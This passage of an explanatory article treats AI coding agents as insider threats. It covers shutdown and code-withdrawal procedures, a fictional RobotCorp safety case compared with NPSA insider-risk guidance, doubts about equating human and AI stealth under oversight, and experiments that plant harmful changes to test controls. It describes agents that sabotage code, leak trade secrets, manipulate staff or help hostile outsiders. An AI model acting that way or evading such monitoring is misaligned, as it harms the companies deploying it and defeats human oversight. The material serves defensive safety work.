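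Shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so the take-down procedure that Barrett and colleagues propose also withdraws all the code the agent has contributed since the last verified version, until someone has rechecked it. Any harmful code that entered the product before the alarm stays there until the withdrawal, so Barrett and colleagues want to trigger a real alarm and measure how long the procedure takes. Companies should run this exercise, since on 19 July OpenAI needed more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its test runs. They should also preserve the agent's memory and files for investigators before deleting anything.

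### A safety case checked against NPSA guidance

Barrett and colleagues also tested whether guidance on human insiders can improve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The safety case is meant to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

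The team compared its draft with the NPSA's guidance on insider risk. Both treated sabotage as an important risk, but the comparison revealed four gaps in the safety case:

- It paid little attention to the disclosure of trade secrets and other commercial information.
- It didn't consider that the agent might influence employees, or teach useful skills to an employee who already intended harm.
- It didn't consider that the agent might give a hostile outsider access to systems or data. The team had left misuse to a separate safety case.
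- It said little about motivation, which the NPSA considers necessary for harmful behaviour, along with capability and opportunity.

The draft had focused on harm that an agent causes by itself. The NPSA guidance drew the team's attention to harm that an agent and a person cause together, whether or not the person realises it. This is an improvement because an employee who wants to steal data may find it easier to direct an agent with broad access than to copy the files themselves.

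For the most part, the team deliberately avoided the question of motivation. It assumed that the agent had harmful goals, and relied on detecting its actions or limiting their effects. This assumption is sensible for a company that can't reliably check a model's goals. An employer could hardly treat every new engineer as a saboteur, because engineers might resign over it and an agent won't.

The exercise supports using NPSA guidance as a checklist for finding neglected risks. It doesn't show that the NPSA's measures work on agents, because RobotCorp doesn't exist and the team had not gathered evidence for its new controls. The team also ran out of time to follow up on the gaps.

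### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Martin and Mercer argue that comparing people with AI systems can be useful even though the two work very differently inside. They say the right kind of anthropomorphism can suggest hypotheses, and they offer their own analogies for that purpose.

Comparing agents to staff becomes risky when the comparison is used as evidence that a control is sufficient. An earlier Google DeepMind safety case assumed that an AI under human-designed oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause severe harm. This treats human and AI stealth as equivalent, which Barrett and colleagues call an "unvalidated assumption". Agents can act faster and produce far more output than people, and they may use strategies that no human would. RobotCorp's team therefore withdrew a related assumption, that oversight works as well on AI as on people, and proposed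 stricter controls.

Official guidance doesn't resolve the disagreement. According to SecureWorld, the AI material in CISA's revised guide covers AI that deceives employees, but not agents as insiders. Separate guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommends introducing agents gradually, with explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight. A good insider-threat programme for staff would include most of these measures, but that doesn't show how well any of them work on agents.

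Martin and Mercer write in the journal version of *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025) that many personnel security measures rest on limited evidence of effectiveness, even when applied to staff. Specialists are still looking for reliable signs that an employee is about to become an insider threat. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

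CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents is one of the best sources available, but it includes only cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. Researchers can use it to study how known insiders behaved, but not to estimate how many insiders escaped detection or how many employees showed the same warning signs and did nothing wrong. Suppose 60% of convicted saboteurs had quarrelled with their manager beforehand, but so had 60% of all other employees. Knowing about a quarrel would then not help an investigator identify saboteurs. The collection also can't include attacks that a security measure prevented, so it is a poor basis for estimating which measures work. Gardner and colleagues describe the lack of dependable data as a known problem in the field.

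Companies may be able to collect better evidence about controls on agents than about controls on staff. A company can plant the same harmful change in 200 test tasks, switch on a control in half of them, and compare how many changes it catches with and without the control. An employer could not ask half its accountants to commit fraud to find out whether compulsory leave exposes it.
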